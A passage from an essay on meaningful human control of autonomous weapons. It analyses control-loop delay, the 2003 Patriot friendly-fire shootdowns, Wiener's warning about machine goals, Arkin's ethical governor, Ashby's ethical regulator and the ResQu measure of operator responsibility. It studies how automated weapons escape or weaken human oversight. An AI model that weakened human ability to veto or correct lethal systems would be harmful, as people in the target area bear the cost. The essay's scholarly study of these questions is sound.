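| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 | −2.3 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 | −1.6 |

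A gain of 0.8 works very well without delay, but with a delay of two steps it makes the drone swing from side to side, and the swings grow without limit. By step 2 the drone has already crossed to the left, but the controller is still using a reading from when the drone was on the right, so it pushes the drone further left. A gain of 0.3 brings the drone back despite the delay, though slowly.

In general, the error dies away only if K is positive and smaller than

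2·sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

At this limit, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. Suppose each step advances the swing by an angle θ, where 2π is a full cycle. The change from one step to the next then also swings, with 2·sin(θ/2) times the amplitude of the error, and K must equal that factor. The change must also be exactly opposite to the error d steps earlier, which happens at the lowest gain when θ = π/(2d+1). Putting this angle into 2·sin(θ/2) gives the formula.

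The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.618 with two and about 0.15 with ten. A controller working from readings ten steps old can remove less than 15% of the error at each step. It can do better by predicting the present from old readings and its own recent commands, but the prediction depends on an accurate model, and people who run, hide or surrender are hard to model.

### The time an operator needs for a veto

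An operator's veto differs from these corrections because she can't apply it by degrees and can normally use it only once. Its effectiveness depends on whether everything it requires can happen before impact.

The Ukrainian Hornet loitering munition covers its last kilometre in about 36 seconds. Suppose the video reaches the operator one second late, she takes six seconds to notice a white sheet and seven more to be sure of it, her command takes half a second to arrive, and the drone needs four seconds to get clear. That adds up to 18.5 seconds, so she can act only on what happens in the first 17.5 seconds of the approach. If the software picks a target only ten seconds before impact, she can't abort in time, even though the abort button works. A faster radio link would hardly help, since she spends 13 of the 18.5 seconds noticing the sheet and making sure of it.

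The harm caused by an operator's delay depends on what the drone does without her input. If it attacks unless she stops it, her delay may let it kill someone who has surrendered. If it breaks off unless she approves, the army misses an attack that it can often try again.

However, a person with only seconds to decide can still have control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot who may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range, relying only on sensors and computers. They think this pilot has meaningful human control, which seems right if the pilot understands the situation before those seconds begin. In 1960, Wiener himself worried about machines whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for people to intervene.

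### The Tornado, March 2003

Two accidents in the invasion of Iraq involved Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system of radars, control stations and missile launchers. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says Patriot's assigned task there was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Patriot had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

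*Patriot Wars*, by the US Army psychologist Hawley (2017), describes the Patriot missile system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles that was designed to intercept them at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is far more air traffic that could be mistaken for a missile. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, but the army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

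At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, instantly killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the RAF's board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery queried the track for a friendly identification code and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometres.

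The symbol was wrong because Patriot's computer classified missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, using very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had.

A friendly code from the Tornado would still have prevented the launch. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without it. Patriot could have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could contact headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The ministry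 calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that refers to the battery's separation from headquarters and not to its firing mode.

The board also found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have corrected its mistake, reclassifying the Tornado as it measured changes in the aircraft's flight path. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

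### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each launch. According to Hawley, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. Near Karbala, Patriot crews mistook his plane for an Iraqi ballistic missile and launched two missiles at it, killing him.

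According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command's investigation found that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and nobody outside this exchange of reports corrected the mistake. The reports acted as positive feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues describe as a returning signal that adds to the input without correcting it.

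In Hawley's account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false missile track where there was nothing. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because they were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile then switched on its own seeker and found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

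The accounts conflict on whether the radars were tracking the jet or a phantom, but they differ less on the order to fire. The Post reports that the centre ordered a launch. According to the passage of the investigation quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of proper procedures, which fits Hawley's version. If Hawley is right, the precaution adopted after the Tornado contributed to White's death, because it had changed the effect of "ready" and not everyone understood the change.

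An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to do so, though there was very little time. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot saw the launch flashes and tried to evade the missiles, which reached him in less than ten seconds. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning hindsight bias.

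### What changed afterwards

Immediately after White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

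Engineers later replaced the standby arrangement with Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls this a step back from fully automated operation. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that better identifies and classifies airborne objects. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and providing a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

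The Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement and control. Patriot had engaged all nine of the campaign's ballistic missiles with apparent success, but the Board pointed out that the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile. With around 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone.

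Training changed less. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that courses were not substantially longer and that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests.

### Errors that no later input can correct

A feedback controller needs errors to work. A thermostat, for example, does not turn on the heat until the room is too cold. This error is acceptable because the room soon warms up and a few cold minutes do no damage.

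Engineers would call the drone with one step's delay stable because its swings eventually shrink to nothing. Before they do, the drone passes 7.6 metres to the left of its path. It could kill a child standing there even though the loop is stable, because stability concerns where the error ends up, not how large it gets along the way.

The point can be put as an equation. Let a(k) be 1 while a person is alive and 0 afterwards, and let h(k) be 1 if a lethal strike hits them at step k and 0 if not. Then

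a(k+1) = a(k)·(1 − h(k))

The operator can bring *a* to 0, but nothing anyone does afterwards can change it. Mathematicians call a state that a system can't leave an absorbing state.

Engineers deal with irreversible failures too. A burst boiler doesn't recover when the pressure falls, so designers fit safety valves and keep the pressure well below the limit. But boiler pressure rises through a range of warning values first. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no such gradual warning that they were about to kill two allies. Their display showed a hostile missile until the end, and the first clear sign of error would have come after the launch.

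The risk of irreversible harm gives a crew reason to use the time they have, but it is not always a reason to hold fire. If the symbol had been accurate, waiting too long could have let a ballistic missile kill the Patriot crew or the troops near Karbala. Still, a crew that can intercept a missile after forty seconds learns more by waiting thirty seconds than by firing at ten. Firing early presumably leaves time for a second shot if the first one misses, but with thousands of friendly flights for every missile, that advantage was probably worth less than another half-minute of measurements.

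### Learning from one engagement to the next

Between engagements, people can change the software, the rules and the training, which may lower the rate of mistakes. This is also a feedback loop, but it controls that rate rather than the outcome of a single engagement. Unlike a correction made during an engagement, it benefits people other than the person who was in danger. Main and Williams, for example, gained nothing from the new cockpit warning. Someone who defends a weapon by arguing that its makers learn from its errors must therefore still justify exposing the first victims to it, perhaps by showing that every alternative would have killed more people.

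This outer loop also has delays. White died less than two weeks after the Tornado crew, but the British summary appeared almost 14 months after the Tornado accident, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White. Other inquiries took even longer. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* states that the inquiry into one British tank's attack on another in March 2003 took 28 months, followed by four months of deliberation inside the ministry. Only improvised fixes could be made before the next accident, and the standby order suggests how such fixes can go wrong.

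Autonomous weapons could do more harm during such delays. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a failure could lead such a weapon to attack many wrong targets. Copies of the same software also tend to share the same fault until somebody updates them. At the reported rate of over a hundred Hornets a day, more than 40,000 would be launched before an inquiry as slow as the Tornado's finished. Manufacturers can send out a software fix much faster, but only after somebody has noticed the fault, and a drone that has destroyed the wrong truck leaves little evidence.

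### Are inquiry, blame and remorse feedback?

An inquiry works much like a control loop. Investigators measure what happened, compare it with what should have happened, and recommend changes. The comparison can go wrong if they choose too narrow a standard. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the Tornado's attackers had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent. By that standard, the attackers made no error. The RAF board accepted that they had followed the rules, but it also asked whether the rules were good enough to protect friendly aircraft, and so found something to correct.

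Other forces can also learn from an inquiry into one force's mistake. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has drawn on the Tornado case as Australia prepares to field a new air-defence missile. Yet Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both aviators ejected safely. The accident shows that the problem has persisted through two decades of attention, but a single accident involving a different service and weapon doesn't prove that nobody learned from the 2003 case.

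Blame fits the engineering description less well. Some philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, have justified blame chiefly by its effect on future conduct, which would make it a correcting signal. P. F. Strawson replied that this leaves out how blame expresses our reaction to the good or ill will people show one another. The two views give different answers in simple cases. Punishing an innocent operator might make other operators more careful, so it could work as feedback, but it would be unjust. An officer who knowingly fired on a friendly aircraft would deserve blame even if he were about to retire and nobody else heard of the case.

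The proposed reprimand in White's case looks like a poor response on either view. It would have corrected an officer who had shown no ill will and whose training, console and orders came from other people. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. That was a judgement about them, and its fairness doesn't depend on its effect on the next Patriot crew.

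Remorse can improve conduct, since someone who feels it will usually take more care. But a person who has killed someone by mistake may fix everything that led to the death and still have reason to feel remorse, because the death cannot be undone. Remorse therefore differs from the feedback in a cruise control, which stops correcting once the car is back at the right speed. The RAF describes a memorial ceremony for Main and Williams whose purpose was not to adjust a classification rule. An American wing commander attended, and an officer read words from Main's and Williams's families.

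## The goal the control system is given

A control loop compares results with a reference value set from outside, much as US Central Command judged the Patriot crew by the existing rules. The loop has no means of checking whether that value is right, whereas the RAF's board questioned the rules themselves.

### Why engineering tests leave out the goal

Let x(k) be a drone's position along a road at step k, in metres, and let r be the position of its aim point. At each step the controller removes a fraction K of the gap between them:

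x(k+1) = x(k) + K·(r − x(k))

Writing e(k) for the error r − x(k), and subtracting both sides from r, gives

e(k+1) = (1 − K)·e(k)

The aim point r has dropped out. Like the earlier loop without delay, this one is stable if K is between 0 and 2. It is accurate if the error soon becomes small. With K = 0.5, an error of 100 metres shrinks to about 10 centimetres in ten steps. It is robust if it still works when the hardware differs from the design. Worn motors might reduce K to 0.4, but the error would still shrink. These results are the same whether r is the position of an ammunition store or of the school beside it. The goal matters to an engineer if the drone lacks the fuel to reach it, but that is a limit on what the drone can do.

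Engineers use "tracking" to mean following a reference value that moves. If the target is a truck that travels 15 metres per step, the drone with K = 0.5 settles 30 metres behind it, since the remaining error is the truck's speed divided by K. A controller that also adds up past errors can remove this lag. Suppose the truck delivers its shells, picks up wounded soldiers and drives towards a field hospital. The better the drone tracks the truck in the engineer's sense, the more certainly it will kill the wounded. The tracking condition for meaningful human control instead requires that the arrival of the wounded affect whether the truck remains the goal.

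An engineer could add an outer loop that abandons the truck as a target when a camera detects stretchers. But this loop also needs a reference value, such as a rule against attacking vehicles that carry wounded people, and somebody has to choose the rule and decide what counts as a stretcher. However many loops the engineer adds, somebody still has to choose the reference value for the outermost one.

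### Wiener's warning about purpose

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is the best-known warning about the goals people give machines. Wiener rejected the common belief that people necessarily remain in command of a machine because they made it. His evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). Their programmers chose which features of the board to consider, but the programs adjusted the weight of each feature by studying games already won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat their programmers.

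Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to learn from. It would have to practise on war games, and the rules for winning those games would become its goal. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that the country did not survive.

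He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from his son's factory then arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. An engineer would measure no error here, because the man asked for £200 and got it. The man also wanted his son to stay alive, but he had not thought to include that in his wish.

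People often discover that a goal is wrong by seeing its first results. Wiener thought speed was dangerous because it takes away the chance to do this. He pointed out that an off switch is not enough if nobody knows when to use it, and compared its owner to a patient with healthy muscles who can't stand up because he can no longer sense his body's position. Slow processes can cause the same trouble if information arrives too late. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Where a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, Wiener wrote, people must be quite sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

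Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* applies Wiener's warning about different time scales to military AI. In a 1964 passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), Wiener comes even closer to the problem of targeting. He asks what happens when we must work out in each situation who is friend and who is enemy, but have handed the decision to a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance". Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles were set in advance in this way, and they were wrong for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

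Wiener's advice is sound but hard to follow, since the man with the talisman was presumably quite sure what he wanted. This difficulty gives designers a reason to slow a machine down or limit what it can do, as well as to think harder about its goal.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009, with money from the US Army Research Office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to build moral limits into the weapon itself. *Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, credits Arkin with first proposing a practical "ethical governor" for robots. He took the name from James Watt's steam-engine governor, in which two weights spin with the engine and swing outwards if it runs too fast, partly closing the steam valve. Both devices keep a machine within preset bounds, but Watt's uses feedback to continually correct the engine's speed, while Arkin's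 blocks or changes a proposed attack before it happens.

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a component that sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It receives the proposed action, sensor data, intelligence from outside sources and a stored set of constraints. It turns the data into simple statements, such as that the target is near a medical facility, and compares them with the constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may or must fire. One prohibition applies whenever the software has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Other constraints are obligations to attack, which come only from the rules of engagement.

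An attack goes ahead only if people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and if the proposed action passes four tests:

1. The software has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation to attack applies.
4. Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected civilian harm within the limit for that target.

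Under the third test, the weapon holds fire even on a lawful target unless its orders require an attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the weapon signals friendly forces to take a prisoner. If those forces are nearby, this partly answers Robert Sparrow's doubt about surrendering to a machine that can't take prisoners.

The whole design depends on the first test. Arkin and colleagues assumed that software could identify targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty, which they admitted was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to eventually do this better than people, because machines can use more sensors and process data faster. Their governor was designed to act on good information about a target once a machine had it.

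### A variable called guilt

A second component, the ethical adaptor, works after an attack. The robot estimates the harm it has done and compares this with its prediction. If the harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, or if a human operator criticises the robot, a variable called "guilt" increases. The adaptor switches off each class of weapon when guilt passes the threshold for that class, which is lower for more destructive weapons. At maximum guilt it switches off every weapon, and the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened. Guilt doesn't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot doesn't feel anything.

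In their worked example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor gives each friendly death an infinite weight and each civilian death a weight of 1. It adds 50 for civilian deaths one level above what the target's importance allows, and 25 for damage to buildings one level above. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

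0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum guilt value is 100. At the new value, the adaptor switches off the bombs, so the helicopter attacks its next target with missiles. The missiles kill more civilians than expected, which raises guilt to the maximum, and the adaptor switches off the remaining weapons.

The team chose these weights arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real missions, but they show how much the system's moral behavior depends on the numbers chosen. By this formula, a single friendly death switches off every weapon, while it would take 134 civilian deaths within the permitted level to do the same. On a mission of high importance the multiplier is 0.5, so the two deaths and the damaged building would add only 38.5. The variable mostly measures how far the harm exceeded what planners had allowed, whereas a person's guilt may be just as great over deaths she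 foresaw and accepted.

### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team demonstrated both components in MissionLab, a program that simulates robot missions. Besides the helicopter's mission, the team simulated two missions of an unmanned aircraft to show how the governor worked. In both, the underlying software proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

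In the first scenario, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it may attack. The governor classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander. This seems the right result, but the rule protected the cemetery rather than the funeral, so it would not have applied if the funeral had taken place in an open field.

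In the second, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a stationary taxi nearby. The governor rejects every release position from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It finds a position that would damage neither and allows the attack, even though the people in the taxi may die.

These simulations show that a program can apply such rules when it has correct facts, but they can't show how often it would have them in a real town, or whether the rules would produce acceptable results in situations the team didn't think of.

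### Proportionality as a constraint

The taxi raises the hardest problem for Arkin's design. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. As a constraint, this might become

H ≤ L(M)

where H is the expected civilian harm, M is the military importance of the target, and L(M) is the most harm that this importance can justify. Software can estimate H from the blast radius and the positions of people and buildings. But M depends on what the war effort needs, and L is a moral judgement about how many lives a given advantage is worth.

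The prototype rated M from 1 to 5 and took L from a table. The table allowed no civilian harm at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm at level 5. The team called these values hypothetical. Any working version would need other values, and the governor would enforce them just as reliably if they were callous. A planner who changed a convoy's rating from 2 to 3 would permit more deaths without changing any of the prohibitions.

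The order of the calculation also matters, because the prototype tried the most effective weapon first. It looked for the release position that would do the least harm, and moved to a weaker weapon only if that harm was above the limit. It could therefore choose a bomb that endangered the taxi when a missile would have spared it. In the prototype's made-up figures, a bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, compared with 20% and 20 feet for a missile. The aircraft carried four missiles, and firing all of them would have had about a 59% chance of success if their chances were independent. Some commanders would accept those odds to spare the people in the taxi. Arkin's team wanted to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that attackers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths, but the program looked for the least harmful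 way to use each weapon without checking whether a weaker one would do less harm.

None of this shows that a machine must do worse than a commander, who also has to weigh lives against military advantage and may do it badly. It also helps that lawyers could examine a table before anyone used it. But officials who write the table make the moral judgement in advance, for whole classes of attack, without knowing who is in the taxi.

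### Can a governor be ethical?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with Watt's governor is misleading because it hides a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself. An army wants to win, and a working ethical governor will sometimes get in the way. Matthias concludes that effective control is impossible in the form Arkin proposed. He told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"), that armies would program whatever interpretation of morality favoured their side. Because the code is secret, neither the public nor the enemy could check it. He would want independent outsiders to design the moral software under democratic control.

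"Impossible" seems too strong. Armies have their own reasons for restraint, such as discipline and the treatment of their own prisoners, and many already let lawyers advise against attacks. But the clash is real, and it would probably appear first in the override. Arkin's team would let an operator lift the adaptor's restrictions after explicitly accepting responsibility and submitting to an outside review. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan discuss such overrides in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2016), together with a program that advises people about their responsibility before a mission.

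Matthias also claims that the rules of engagement contradict each other. He cites rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin reproduced in his book. One protected civilians and civilian objects, while another made enemy aircraft legitimate targets if they were flying over enemy territory. On his reading, the second rule covers civilian airliners. The governor would apply the rule protecting civilians, because it tests prohibitions before obligations. But it would do so only if the software recognised the aircraft as civilian, and the crew of USS Vincennes had failed to recognise an airliner as civilian.

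Matthias's deeper objection is that the governor treats ethics as correcting deviations from a "reference ethical action", and so leaves out conscience and dissent. A soldier can follow every rule and still conclude that an order is wrong, or that one of the rules is. The governor can reject an attack only by applying a constraint that someone has already given it. In the interview he draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom a tool works only within purposes that people have set, whereas people can set their own.

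Arkin's control system could prevent some unlawful attacks without having a conscience. Arkin and colleagues admit that their design can't represent compassion directly, but they argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still shows compassion, because legislators have already put much of it into those laws. The case of the goat-herding girl is a counterexample, because compassion gave Paul Scharre's team a reason to spare her even though the law may have allowed them to kill her.

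Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, construct an artificial case in which one choice is clearly better, but identifying it requires knowing whether a certain computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can determine this for every program. The result is correct, but it is a weak objection to Arkin because a soldier in the same position couldn't reliably work out the answer either.

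Arkin generally answers his critics by comparing robots with human soldiers. He set out to test whether autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers do, and his team considers a robot that can give up its weapons after unexpected harm better than one that can't. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) describes this consequence-based defense of such weapons as a minority position. Sparrow objects in *Robots and respect* that the comparison with soldiers depends on a controversial, essentially consequentialist moral theory. The governor itself is less consequentialist than the case for using it, because no military advantage can outweigh one of its prohibitions. Fewer civilian deaths would also be a strong reason to use it on almost any moral theory, though they would not show that a person had control over any particular death.

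A weapon could obey these rules perfectly in a war that was not worth fighting. The philosopher Peter Asaro points out in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that more ethical robots do not make wars more ethical, because the war itself may be unjust. The aim of the war is the control system's outermost reference value, and the governor does not evaluate it.

### Ashby's ethical regulator

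Mick Ashby, a writer on cybernetics, tried to list everything that a machine, a person, a government or any other regulator needs to behave ethically. His *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) gives nine requirements. Six make a regulator effective: a purpose, true information, a sufficient variety of possible actions, the ability to predict their effects, the intelligence to choose between them, and influence over the thing it regulates. Ashby multiplies the scores for these six, so a regulator that scores 0.9 out of 1 on each has an overall effectiveness of 0.53, and a score near zero on any one brings the overall effectiveness close to zero. He warns that nobody can measure the scores meaningfully and that the formula is a guide to how the requirements depend on one another.

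The other three requirements are ethics, integrity and transparency. Ashby defines the ethics requirement as having rules with unambiguous priorities. He uses "ethical" to mean acceptable in a particular society, whose laws and customs supply the rules. For instance, if legislators decide that the driver of a runaway train should minimise deaths, their decision turns a dilemma into a rule that a machine can follow. He accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey evil laws, such as those of Nazi Germany, but leaves that problem to politics.

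The ethics requirement does slightly more than name the problem. It separates a system's goals from the rules that limit how it may pursue them, and it would make the people who wrote the Kosovo rules decide which came first. Transparency would also partly answer Matthias's complaint about secret code. But the requirement leaves open what the priorities should be. Suppose one state programs its munitions to put sparing people who have surrendered above destroying the target, and another programs its munitions to do the reverse. Both sets of rules have clear priorities and each follows its own state's law, so both weapons meet the ethics requirement by Ashby's definition. The abstract of an earlier version of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* calls being ethical "absolute with respect to a particular ethical schema", but people disagree about which schema to choose.

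Ashby's approach also requires legislators to settle dilemmas in advance, but the law of war often uses words like "excessive" and "feasible", which leave the decision to a commander who knows the circumstances. States would have to agree on much more precise words before a machine could follow the law in Ashby's sense.

### Are good values a form of control?

AI researchers use the term "value alignment" for giving a machine goals that match human values. Suppose engineers built an aligned munition, one that weighed every relevant reason as a wise and humane commander would. It is not obvious whether people would control it or no longer need to.

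The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes control as having several aspects: whether a system follows a person's values or instructions, and whether that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene in what it does, and can change or stop it. Control is also more robust if it holds in a wider range of circumstances. On this view value alignment is only part of control, since a munition could be perfectly aligned while nobody understood it or could call it back. Some aspects can conflict. Nyholm takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the example of a self-driving car that obeys a passenger's order to stop in the middle of a motorway and causes a crash. A car with better values would be safer because it would disobey that order.

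Nyholm also asks when control is good in itself. People admire self-control, and he suggests that a machine can extend its users' agency, and that a military unit that keeps its AI under control therefore shows a kind of collective self-control. This fits the idea that a commander must make a weapon's responses her own. But self-control includes being able to stop oneself, so a unit that gave its munitions excellent values but no abort link would have only partial self-control.

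By contrast, it is usually wrong to control another person. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, and he worries mainly about what it symbolises to dominate machines that look human, which loitering munitions do not. The contrast is still a problem for anyone who wants to answer Matthias by building a machine with a real conscience. Such a machine would have to be able to refuse its orders, and the closer it came to being a person, the harder it would be to justify commanding it to kill. Wiener saw a similar contradiction in slavery, where masters wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, although complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible.

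A munition can share its commander's values without being under her control. Two clocks set to the same time will agree, but moving the hands of one doesn't move the hands of the other. Similarly, the munition may spare a family for the same reasons she would have, but if she changes her mind after launch, nothing changes in the munition unless a communication link connects them.

The person who set the clocks did control what both of them show. Giving a machine good values also exercises control in advance, as an artillery officer does when she aims before firing. It may give a great deal of control to the engineers and officials who choose the values, and very little to the commander who launches the munition. For the commander, alignment is closer to a substitute for control. It could be a good substitute, particularly if the commander is cruel, and a munition would be right to refuse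 an order to kill prisoners. But the people who chose its values would then have prevailed over the person responsible for the attack.

Designers can reduce the conflict by letting the machine's values prevent attacks but never start them. A person would have to choose each target, and a governor could still block the attack. Mistakes in the machine's values would then lead mostly to missed attacks. Arkin's design does not go this far, because his simulated aircraft found their own targets within areas that people had approved. The arrangement suits some weapons better than others. If a Patriot battery's governor wrongly blocked it from firing at a real ballistic missile, the people under the missile could die.

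## The human operator as part of the loop

If a weapon's software may block attacks but never start them, a person has to choose or approve every target. That brings human judgement into the outcome only if the person exercises it. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone who sits in a room and must press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A person fires every shot, but she doesn't know what she is shooting at or what the shot will do, so her control over the weapon is far from meaningful.

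Horowitz and Scharre think operators must make conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to tell whether an attack is lawful. They also require well-tested weapons and trained operators. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, went further and asked for full awareness of the target area and a way to call off every attack. Horowitz and Scharre reject this because soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and even projectiles as simple as rocks can't be called back once thrown.

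An army can provide the information, the tested weapon and the training on Horowitz and Scharre's list, but whether the operator makes a conscious decision is up to her. No one can tell from her approvals alone whether she thought about them or just pressed the button because the light came on. Researchers have studied this by calculating how much operators' choices depend on the machine, and by giving people bad advice to see whether they follow it.

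### Measuring the operator's share

The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a number for the human share in what a person and a machine do together. Let Y be the machine's recommendation, to strike or not to strike, and let X be the operator's choice, which determines what happens. Her share is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

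H is entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the operator's choice once the machine's recommendation is known. The share is 0 if the recommendation always reveals her choice, and 1 if it reveals nothing about it.

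Suppose the machine recommends striking in half of all cases, and the operator departs from its advice 5% of the time, whichever way the advice goes. She then strikes in half of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = −0.05·log₂ 0.05 − 0.95·log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

Her share is therefore about 0.29. It is much larger than 5% because entropy weights rare events heavily. The same calculation gives very different results for operators with other habits.

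| What the operator does | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 |
| Departs from one recommendation in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Vetoes one recommended strike in ten and never strikes against advice | 0.24 |
| Departs from one recommendation in 20 | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |

The person with the light bulb correctly scores 0, but the operator who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, although nothing about the target affects what she does. This is because the formula measures an operator's influence without accounting for her reasons. Two operators who each depart from 5% of recommendations both score 0.29, even if one does so when she sees a white flag and the other when she rolls a one on a twenty-sided die.

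A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose an operator examines every target carefully and agrees with the machine each time because it makes no mistakes that day. Her share for that day is 0, even though she would have stopped a wrongful attack if the machine had recommended one. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, what she would have done is what matters. A veto that she uses once in a thousand cases also adds almost nothing to her score, but it may save somebody's life.

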